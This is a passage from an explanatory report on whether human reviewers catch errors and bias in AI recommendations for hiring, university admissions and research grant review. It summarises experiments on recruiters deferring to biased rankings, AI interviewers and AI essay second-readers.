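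People may also avoid an explanation altogether. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes a study in which Alex Chan asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of who would default. Chan found that people avoid looking at the AI's reasons when those reasons would make them morally uncomfortable.

### Judging first

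Several of MIT Solve's screeners asked for a different remedy. They wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper on how people can supervise AI, cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people and AI did worse together if the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-review software that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's. The software then displays the two evaluations side by side, with excerpts from the document as evidence.

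The obvious reason is that checking takes time. At two and a half minutes each, 1,000 applications take one person 42 hours, and an employer that pays for those hours loses most of the benefit it bought the software for.

Judging first protects a reviewer from following a bad recommendation, but it also keeps people too close to their first answer, as in the advice experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled. A reviewer who is right 72% of the time and has a model that is right 85% of the time needs to defer to the model in most disagreements, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters already deferred too rarely. Combining the two verdicts with a formula would avoid this problem.

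An employer could also have recruiters judge only a random tenth of the 1,000 applications before seeing the AI's view, which would take about four hours. The employer would learn how often the recruiters and the software disagree, including about applications the software would have rejected before a recruiter read them. The other 900 applicants would get no extra protection, though.

### Paying people to check

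In the model, people would also check more if they had more to lose from mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Participants with access to the AI almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, yet were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made them follow the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI.

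The AI was always wrong, so trusting it less was bound to help. With a model that is 85% accurate, a recruiter might respond to the same incentives by overruling more of its right answers. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had a bonus for accuracy and still did worse than the model.

Paying for checks also gets harder as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon make this argument in research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose each check takes a dollar's worth of a reviewer's effort, and the employer pays a bonus for every mistake found. If the AI is wrong one time in four, a $4 bonus makes checking worthwhile. If it is wrong one time in 100, the bonus has to be $100. In selection, the employer also has to know that a recommendation was wrong before it can pay, and it usually never finds out whether rejecting an applicant was a mistake.

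An employer could counter this by planting fictitious applications with recommendations it knows are wrong. Reviewers would then have errors to find, and the employer could see who was checking. But reviewers would spend time on applicants who don't exist, and might distrust the software more than its real mistakes justify.

Reviewers who rarely make decisions themselves may also get worse at making them. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who trusted it more said they thought less critically about its output. A survey cannot show that AI weakened anyone's skills, and people may sensibly think less about tasks the AI does well. But the researchers' concern applies to recruiters who only catch exceptions, because people who never make the ordinary decisions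 get little practice for the hard ones. Recruiters could get that practice by judging some of the files without AI, but if the AI is more accurate than they are, the applicants in those files would get worse decisions.

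## Do human reviewers catch a biased recommendation?

Unlike a random mistake, bias in a model repeatedly harms applicants from the same group. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, found racial disparities in pymetrics' scores. Employers often rely on human reviewers to correct such bias, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of hiring software partly to prevent discrimination. A reviewer can correct a bias by noticing it or by choosing different people for other reasons.

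### Choosing among equals

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 US adults to screen applicants for 16 occupations. Half were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and half were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Their names and membership of groups such as a Black student union indicated their race. All were men. The fifth applicant had experience for a different job, so choosing him suggested that the participant was not paying attention.

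ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could use four of similar quality for each job. Participants chose three of the four applicants, so they had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants screened applicants for one job without AI, then for three more with AI recommendations that the researchers had set themselves. The neutral AI recommended one applicant from each group, and the severely biased AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and copied the result, which favoured White applicants about 75% of the time. They also tested bias in the opposite direction.

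The table shows how likely participants were to choose two White applicants and one other. It covers 1,526 screening tasks. Wilson and colleagues excluded the 15% of tasks in which a participant chose the unqualified applicant, as well as tasks in which an error produced the wrong mix of recommendations.

| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
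| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| White applicants only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Other group only | 9% | 14% |

Without AI or with neutral AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased AI, their choices favoured one group as much as the recommendations did. The widely quoted 90% figure comes from well-paid jobs with severely biased AI. It is the chance that a participant chose a majority from the favoured group, not that group's share of the people chosen. At 90%, a White applicant had a 95% chance of selection and an equally good applicant from the other group had a 55% chance, compared with about 75% each without AI. The other group's selection rate was therefore 58% of the White applicants' rate, far below the four-fifths threshold.

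#### A test of unconscious associations

Some participants took an *implicit association test* before screening, and the rest took it afterwards. The test asks people to sort words and pictures quickly by pressing keys. If someone sorts faster when "White" shares a key with "high status", psychologists infer that the person associates the two. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

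Taking the test first made participants up to 13% more likely to choose against racial stereotypes, for example by choosing a majority of Black or Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs. The evidence is fairly weak, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended. The test may have changed which applicants people favoured without making them better at spotting a biased list. If a list already favoured Black applicants, the same change would have made the outcome less balanced. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices.

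#### What following the AI cost

Participants did not choose worse applicants by following the AI. The four applicants were equally good and time was short, so it was reasonable to let a recommendation break the tie. The experiment cannot show whether participants would have followed a biased AI that recommended clearly worse people. But near-ties are common in selection. If an employer has 60 good applicants for ten jobs and uses a biased score to choose among them, its hires will reflect the bias even though all ten are good.

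The participants also had almost no chance to notice the bias. Each saw only one list from each kind of AI, and an AI that picked two of the four applicants at random would pick both from the same group a third of the time. A recruiter who uses the same software for months would see more lists and have a better chance of noticing a pattern. Wilson and colleagues cite a smaller experiment in which an AI favoured either German or Turkish applicants, and people relied on its recommendations less once they noticed the bias.

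In their own results, participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them hardly changed their choices when severe bias followed the usual stereotype, with only White applicants recommended for well-paid jobs and no White applicants for low-paid ones. When the bias was reversed, such participants' choices shifted by 49 percentage points. Perhaps they recognised the familiar form of discrimination but missed the unfamiliar one. The analysis was exploratory, so this finding needs a separate test.

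The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and most were probably not recruiters. When asked about their hiring experience, they most often answered "a small amount". Experience did not help predict who followed the AI, but an experiment with professionals would better test whether experience matters.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as applicants, coincidentally the same number as in the US study. Each applicant solved as many sums as possible in five minutes, and also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

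Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two of these applicants. The HR staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. They all saw each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and a score that stood in for an interview.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that left out both. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

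The warning seems to have made little difference. Professionals followed the two AIs equally often and rated them equally fair. They did not follow either very much. When an AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

#### How a weak influence changed the outcome

This slight influence was enough to change who was favoured because the professionals' own preferences were also weak. Without AI, they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. That advantage disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that it turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The full report more cautiously describes a smaller advantage for women overall,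 with bias against them among male professionals.

The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians without AI. German professionals had shown such a bias, and the fair AI, which ignores nationality, did not reduce it.

The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. Only 17% had said an applicant's gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% had said the same about nationality. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study with a similar result. People chose from lists that software had balanced by gender, and this reduced gender bias in some professions but not in those where people had strong preferences.

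#### The employer's interests first

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals. Several would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy, and they generally put their employer's interests and instructions before their own view of what was fair. One German interviewee said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

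These 13 people were volunteers, and the full sample of 1,411 professionals gave a more balanced written answer. They leaned very slightly towards fairness when asked whether it mattered more to choose the best performers or to give everyone a fair chance. But the interviews point to a problem that more attentive reviewers would not solve. A reviewer may notice that a model favours men but leave its recommendation unchanged because they believe the company wants the model's choice.

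The experiment gave professionals a financial reason to do the same. The HR staff chose people who had solved about 60 sums, with or without AI. Always following the generic AI would have raised that figure to 65, and always following the fair one to 61. The models' advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, but the professionals may also have been choosing carelessly. The people they chose to hire or lend to were no better than a random draw, and without AI, the applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in their choices. Someone clicking at random would also go against half of the AI's recommendations. Real hiring managers, who have to work with the person they choose, might pay more attention to the AI, to the applicant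 or to both.

### Recruiters who could look elsewhere

Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers studied the company's recruiters doing their normal work. They analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, the software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could choose from this list or skip it, and could then search the whole database. On average, recruiters contacted 23 people per job. The search results hid names, photos, dates of birth and gender. When people had not stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from their first names.

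The measure of fairness here is the rate at which women were selected divided by the rate for men. Suppose a database contains 400 women and 600 men, and a recruiter contacts 8 women and 15 men. The rates are 2% and 2.5%, so the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, which in this example would require 40% of the people contacted to be women, the same share as in the database.

| People on the list | Ratio |
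|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, if Jobindex contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the AI's list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the AI's list therefore contacted a more balanced group than either the AI or recruiters working without it would have. Balance did not seem to reduce relevance, since jobs with more balanced lists received very slightly more favourable replies.

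#### When recruiters chose to use the AI

Recruiters decided whether to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job looked, so jobs were not assigned to the two methods at random. If recruiters tended to skip the list for electricians and use it for office staff, the lists made with AI would contain more women even if the AI had no effect. The ratio does not correct for this because it compares everyone in the database, whether or not they are qualified for the job.

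The AI's own recommendations suggest that the jobs did differ. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The same calculation for the full lists of 100 gives 0.66 where recruiters used them and about 0.61 where they did not. The AI's lists were thus 0.03 to 0.05 more balanced for the first set of jobs, before any recruiter had touched them. The recruiters' lists were 0.04 more balanced for those jobs, so the choice of jobs could explain most or all of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI. (Kaya and Bogers give the recruiters' gain as 0.063 at one point, but that is the figure for their later searches alone.)

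The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI's list is stronger. For the jobs where they used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top recommendations and 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from it. Both figures cover the same jobs, although recruiters may have chosen more people from the list for some jobs than for others. The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.73 for everyone whose summary they saw to 0.78 for those whose full CV they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think the extra scrutiny made the choices fairer.

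An average ratio of 0.85 hides large differences between occupations. Recruiters contacted women in the electrician category at 0.59 times the rate for men, but women in executive management at 1.39 times the rate for men. Men had the higher rate in 74 of the 87 categories, including childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women.

### Why the results differ

Evidence from other employers is mixed. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) examines "meta-algorithmic judgments" and the diversity of hiring at a large company with many sites. Wilson and colleagues list it among several studies that disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what reviewers could see and do.

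| | US experiment | German and Italian experiment | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group identity | Race visible | Gender and nationality visible | Gender hidden |
| Reviewers | Mostly lay people | HR and banking professionals | Recruiters at work |
| Whom they could choose | Three of five applicants | One of two applicants | Anyone in the database |
| Effect of the AI's bias | Almost fully passed on | Partly passed on | Partly corrected |

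Jobindex's recruiters could not have corrected the list by noticing that it contained too few women, unless the CVs revealed gender. More likely, their criteria differed somewhat from the AI's, and the women on the list met them more often. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI had learned some of its bias from older choices, made when recruiters could still see names and photos. Reviewers with independent reasons for their choices can reduce a bias they are unaware of. The participants in the US experiment had no such reasons, because the researchers had removed every difference in quality between the candidates.

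Hiding applicants' identities from reviewers prevents them from adding some of their own biases, such as the German professionals' preference for Germans. But it would probably not have helped in the US experiment, where people showed no racial preference without AI. If the AI had still known each applicant's race, its recommendations would have been just as biased, and the participants would have had no way to notice.

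Professional experience seems to matter less. The HR and banking staff resisted the biased AI no more than the fair one, even after a warning that few employers would give. Jobindex's recruiters had more to base a judgment on, because they were working with full CVs and real vacancies.

Recruiters' freedom to search probably mattered a great deal. The ratios for the two sources of candidates, 0.79 and 0.88, average out to the overall 0.85 only if about a quarter of the people contacted came from the AI's list. Recruiters found the other three-quarters themselves, so most of their choices did not depend on its recommendations. An employer that wants the same protection would have to let reviewers look beyond the people its software recommends, and give them time to do it. When a position draws thousands of applications, few reviewers would get through many of them.

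Employers can also look for bias across many lists, where it is much easier to see than in a single one. Suppose a fair AI would favour White applicants in half of its lists, and a moderately biased one favours them in 15 out of 20. A reviewer who sees one list learns almost nothing, but a fair AI would produce 15 or more such lists out of 20 only about 2% of the time. However, someone has to keep count and know which group each applicant belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from taking it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to guess it from first names.

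## Is it better to split the task than to share the verdict?

An employer can give an AI and a recruiter different jobs instead of having the recruiter review the AI's verdict. For example, the AI can interview applicants and the recruiter can judge their answers. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review included too few experiments of this kind to show whether dividing the work helps, but field experiments with AI interviewers have since provided better evidence.

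### An AI that asks the questions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European firms. Of the 70,884 applications the company received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose.

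The AI interviewed applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics such as work experience and willingness to work shifts, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

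| Per 10,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 | 12% |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 | 17% |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. Most of PSG's recruiters (61%) had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. The figures count everyone assigned to each interviewer, so the AI group did better even though about 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI and 7% because the system failed.

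The gain in retention came from hiring more people. Among those who started work, 82% in both groups were still there after a month. This suggests that PSG's recruiters had been turning away suitable applicants. (Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.)

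A month is a short time, even in an industry where most workers may leave within a year. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis.

#### Better questions or a fresh pair of eyes

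Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's interviews gave recruiters more useful information. These interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the human-led ones. Applicants' answers to the AI also had more of the features, such as back-and-forth, that predicted an offer when a person did the interview. In the 2026 version of their paper, they emphasise consistency. If dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the interviewers. The AI removes much of that variation while still adapting its questions to each applicant.

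Recruiters covered fewer topics partly because they cut more interviews short. They ended about 25% of their interviews after finding that the applicant did not meet a requirement, compared with 7% for the AI. This saves time if the requirement is firm, such as living close enough to commute. But a recruiter who stops asking questions has decided on only part of the evidence. The recruiters in Avery and colleagues' study also seemed to decide after the first answer.

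The two groups also differed in who made the hiring decision. When a person conducted the interview, that person later decided whether to make an offer, but when the AI conducted it, the decision fell to a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant. Some of the gain could therefore come from separating interviewing from deciding, whether a person or an AI does the interviewing. An employer could test this by having one recruiter interview and another decide, which the experiment did not try.

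Recruiters also rated the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, at 2.01 versus 1.90 on a three-point scale, mainly because they gave fewer of the lowest marks. But they gave those ratings less weight in their decisions and gave the English test more. If the test is a better predictor of who will stay than a recruiter's impression, this shift in weight alone could have improved their choices.

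In the experiment, dividing the work did better than leaving both parts to people. But no group had software decide who got an offer, and a formula that combined the interview ratings with the test scores might have done better still. Kuncel and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that.

#### Time and money

The AI could interview people at any hour, but recruiters took longer to review its interviews. Among people who applied remotely and later started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. An employer that automates interviews without giving staff time to review them may lose applicants to faster competitors.

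The savings were also modest, because recruiters' wages in the Philippines are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview there costs about $2.48 and an AI interview $1.30 to $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. The AI would pay for itself after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price and never at the highest. In a high-wage country, where they estimate that a human interview costs $6.37, the AI would pay for itself after 2,000 to 3,000. For PSG, filling more jobs from the same number of applicants was probably worth more than cheaper interviews.

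### What an applicant's choice gives away

Of the applicants who chose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience was probably a large part of the reason, since the AI could interview them as soon as they received the invitation. The set-up may also have nudged some of them, because the AI called applicants who did not reply in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

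Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in English, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person, and 48 out of 100 on the analytical test, compared with 50. An employer could therefore learn something about applicants' ability from their choice. For example, if 70 of 100 strong applicants and 86 of 100 weak ones chose the AI, 78% would choose it overall, as in the experiment. But 68% of those who chose a person would be strong, compared with 45% of those who chose the AI.

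Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi studied this in a 2026 follow-up, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises. They used data from the experiment to build a model of three situations:

- If the employer ignores the choice, applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better. More people get jobs, including more who are poorly suited, so applicants gain and the employer loses.
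- If the employer uses the choice and applicants don't know, it hires more accurately. Strong applicants gain and weak ones lose.
- If everyone knows that the choice counts, applicants choose strategically. The employer and strong applicants still gain slightly, and weak applicants still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

In the model's simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall result. PSG did not try the three policies, so this result is a prediction of how employers and applicants would behave. PSG's recruiters could not see whether remote applicants had chosen their interviewer or been assigned one. A real employer that marked applicants down for choosing the AI would also penalise those who chose it because they were free only at night.

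### When the AI also rates the answers

PSG's recruiters had the recording and transcript of each interview and judged the answers themselves. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested an AI interviewer that also rates the answers. The software belongs to the recruitment company micro1, where two of the four researchers work. The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. The recruiter then gets a report that rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

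In the larger of two experiments, micro1 advertised a junior web developer job and received about 37,000 applications. The researchers removed people who had applied more than once, which left 34,493 applicants. They randomly assigned 8,957 to conventional screening, in which a recruiter saw each résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. They invited the other 25,536 to the AI interview, and the recruiter for that group also saw the reports.

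A hiring manager then interviewed the 35 people on each group's shortlist without knowing which group they came from. Nineteen of the 35 from the AI group passed, compared with 12 of the 35 chosen from résumés, counting no-shows as failures. If the AI interview made no difference, a gap that large would still arise about 15% of the time. The gap grows and looks less like chance after adjusting for the finalists' characteristics. But those characteristics include résumé scores, and the reports led recruiters to choose people with different résumé scores, so the adjusted figure is hard to interpret.

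The smaller experiment used 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Recruiters saw the reports for a random half of them and only the résumés and match scores for the rest. They shortlisted 140 people. Of those chosen with the reports, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without them. Chance would produce a gap like that about 3% of the time. However, each recruiter worked either with reports or without them, so the recruiters with reports may have been better at the job.

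The reports probably helped by exposing exaggerated résumés. In the larger experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI 96% of the time about whether the applicant had shown any skill, and was stricter than the AI when they disagreed.

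The reports were most informative about people with little experience. Aka and colleagues used micro1's past records to predict who would pass the final interview. They measured how often a model gave a higher rank to a candidate who passed than to one who failed, which would happen half the time by chance. Adding the AI's ratings raised this figure from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs.

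The division of work was less clear at micro1 than at PSG. micro1's recruiters seldom opened the recordings or transcripts, so they relied on the AI's ratings of answers they had not heard. In the larger experiment, only 287 of the roughly 6,400 people who completed the interview met the AI's passing standard. Recruiters could shortlist anyone, but they concentrated on those 287. The software had in effect made most of the rejections before a person chose the 35 finalists.

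#### Passing an interview and doing the job

Passing the final interview means that a manager liked what an applicant said, before anyone had seen the applicant work. The AI and the manager may also have rewarded the same thing, such as talking fluently about code, whether or not it helps people write good code. Aka and colleagues have no data on how well anyone performed once hired.

Suppose 60% of the people who pass the final interview would do the job well, compared with 40% of those who fail. The AI group's seven extra passes would then mean only one or two more good workers among its 35 finalists.

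The company also hires only people who pass. Unless the AI's report contains something that the manager misses, 60% of the hires would do well whichever way the company drew up the shortlist, and the AI would mainly save the manager's time. At the pass rates in the larger experiment, to find ten people who pass, a manager would have to interview about 18 with the AI's help and about 29 without it. If the report does contain something that the manager misses, the hires would be better too, but the company could learn that only from their later performance.

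PSG's outcomes are more useful in this respect because starting a job and staying for a month are events rather than opinions. But they show little about how well people worked.

#### The applicants who dropped out

Three-quarters of the people micro1 invited to the AI interview never completed it. This makes the larger experiment harder to interpret, because the two shortlists came from different kinds of applicants. About 22% of those who completed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn within five months, compared with 16% of those who did not. Even among those who completed it and failed, 21% reported a new job. The people who finished were probably looking harder for work, and may also have prepared more carefully for the final interview. Those differences, rather than the reports, could account for some of the 20-point gap in pass rates.

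The smaller experiment avoids this problem because everyone in it had completed the interview. Its gap was a similar 17.5 points, which suggests the reports themselves helped. Neither estimate is precise enough to show how much of the larger experiment's gap came from keener applicants. The smaller experiment's result also applies only to people willing to spend 40 minutes talking to an AI.

Jabarian and Henkel handled the problem differently by comparing everyone assigned to each type of interviewer. If many people had abandoned the AI interview, PSG would have hired fewer of those assigned to it, and the AI's results would have been worse. In the micro1 experiment, each shortlist had 35 places regardless of how many people dropped out, so good applicants could leave without lowering the pass rate.

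An employer may not mind if good applicants drop out before completing the interview. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are good and a quarter of those 100 complete the interview, 25 good applicants remain for ten jobs. The other 75 have lost any realistic chance of a job without anyone assessing them. Applicants' recorded characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so an employer can't easily tell whom it is losing. Women were slightly more likely to drop out than men.

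Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview saved recruiters 78 hours but took about 4,170 hours from the applicants who stayed, or roughly 53 hours for each hour saved.

### A second reader who works separately

An organisation that wants the AI's judgment as well as its questions can have a person and an AI score the same work separately. Neither sees the other's score, so the person can't follow the AI. A second person steps in only when the two disagree.

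Standardised tests have combined human and machine scoring for decades. In 1999 the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, began using one human reader and a program called e-rater to score each essay. A second person read the essay if the two scores differed by more than one point on a six-point scale.

Universities have begun doing the same with application essays. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology among those using AI in admissions. Virginia Tech's applicants write four short essays, and two people scored each one until 2025. According to Fortune (2025), an AI model trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring guide has replaced one of the two scorers.

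At Virginia Tech, a person and an AI each score an essay on a 12-point scale (*FAQs*, 2025). Another person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points. When both readers were people, the scores had to differ by more than four. Admissions staff still make every admission decision. The university reports that its researchers tested the AI for accuracy and fairness, but the FAQs contain no results.

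#### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more mistakes but takes more of people's time. The figures below are for a hypothetical case in which each reader, human or AI, gives the right score to 30% of essays and is one point off on 40%, two points off on 20%, three on 8% and four on 2%. The two readers' errors are unrelated, and wrong scores are as likely to be too high as too low. In 1,000 essays, the human reader makes 100 serious errors, meaning scores three or four points off.

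| Another person reads the essay if the scores differ by | Extra readings | Serious errors sent to another person | Serious errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4 points | 33 | 19 | 81 |
| More than 3 points | 97 | 41 | 59 |
| More than 2 points | 233 | 69 | 31 |
| More than 1 point | 469 | 87 | 13 |

Lowering the threshold from four points to two adds 200 readings and catches 50 more errors, or one for every four readings. Lowering it from two points to one catches only one more error for every 13 extra readings, because most of the new disagreements are small and harmless. The right threshold depends on how the harm to a misjudged applicant compares with the value of a reader's time.

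Virginia Tech could use a stricter threshold because the AI did half of the first readings. On these figures, the old system needs 2,033 human readings per 1,000 essays and the new one needs 1,233, about 40% fewer. With 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025 and four essays each, that would save about 184,000 readings. The saving would be smaller if the AI were less accurate than a person, since it would trigger more unnecessary checks.

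The university might also get more from the scores it already has by averaging them. It describes the AI as confirming the human score. If that means the human score stands whenever the AI's is within two points, the AI's smaller disagreements have no effect on the final score. Averaging would reduce the typical error from about 1.5 points to 1.1 without any extra reading, as long as the two readers are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated.

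A fixed threshold also treats all disagreements of the same size alike. An applicant whose essays get a 3 from one reader and a 6 from the other may be rejected either way, while a difference between 8 and 10 could decide a borderline case. An admissions office could save effort by asking for another reading only when the two scores would lead to different decisions.

#### When both readers make the same mistake

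Two readers who agree may both be wrong. A fluent but empty essay could impress a tired person and an AI equally. If 40 of the 100 serious errors in the example came from something that misled both readers to the same degree, the readers' scores would match in those cases and no threshold would catch the errors. A two-point threshold would then catch about 41 errors instead of 69.

A model trained to reproduce human readers' scores will also learn some of their prejudices, such as a preference for a certain kind of hardship story. A second reader is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the first, and an AI that copied the first reader perfectly would never catch that reader's mistakes. Yet developers may cite a model's close agreement with people as proof of its accuracy.

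To find mistakes that the AI and the human readers share, an office has to check some essays on which they agreed. An office handling 230,000 essays could have another person read a random 1% of the ones on which they agreed, without seeing the earlier scores. On the figures above, this would take about 1,800 readings and find about 70 serious errors even if the AI's errors were unrelated to the human readers'. A much higher number would suggest that the AI and the human readers were making the same mistakes. The new reader might make them too, so the office would learn more by also checking how the students it admitted did later.

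## How do research funders use AI, and who checks the rejections?

Research funders usually have several experts score each proposal, but willing experts are getting scarce. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that researchers turn down nine in ten requests to review for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder. Applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review*. Together, these changes cut the average applicant's chance of success by more than 70%.

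AI has made proposals quicker to write. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* describes a study of 12 funders whose applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that tighter budgets also play a part, because researchers compete harder when there are fewer grants.

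AI also makes weak proposals harder to spot. According to *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, only about 5% of proposals for the Marie Curie fellowships now score below the quality threshold, down from about 20%, so reviewers can set aside fewer of them as clearly too weak.

Most funders that use AI do not use it in funding decisions. *Funding by Algorithm* (2025), a handbook for funders by Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, has five case studies. In one, the Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers. Among the five, only the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to score proposals before reviewers see them.

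### What counts as a good proposal

Funders may wait a decade to see how a project turns out, while employers can see within months how new staff perform. Even a sound project can fail through bad luck. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Funders also have a selective labels problem, since they rarely learn what a rejected project would have found. Most tests of AI therefore measure whether it agrees with reviewers.

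Reviewers don't agree much with each other. Thelwall and colleagues studied 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and physical sciences. The scores of two reviewers who read the same proposal had an average correlation of 0.24.

The researchers then had six small and medium-sized language models score the same applications on a computer cut off from the internet, as UKRI required. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each proposal ten times with varied instructions. It gave nearly every proposal a similar, fairly high mark, so only its ranking was useful. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of a single reviewer. A funder using Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

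These correlations roughly indicate how useful an AI reviewer would be. The table shows validities, taking the criterion to be the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give. All scores are on the same scale and equally weighted.

| Who scores the proposal | Validity |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.38 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and the AI | 0.66 |
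| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and the AI | 0.72 |

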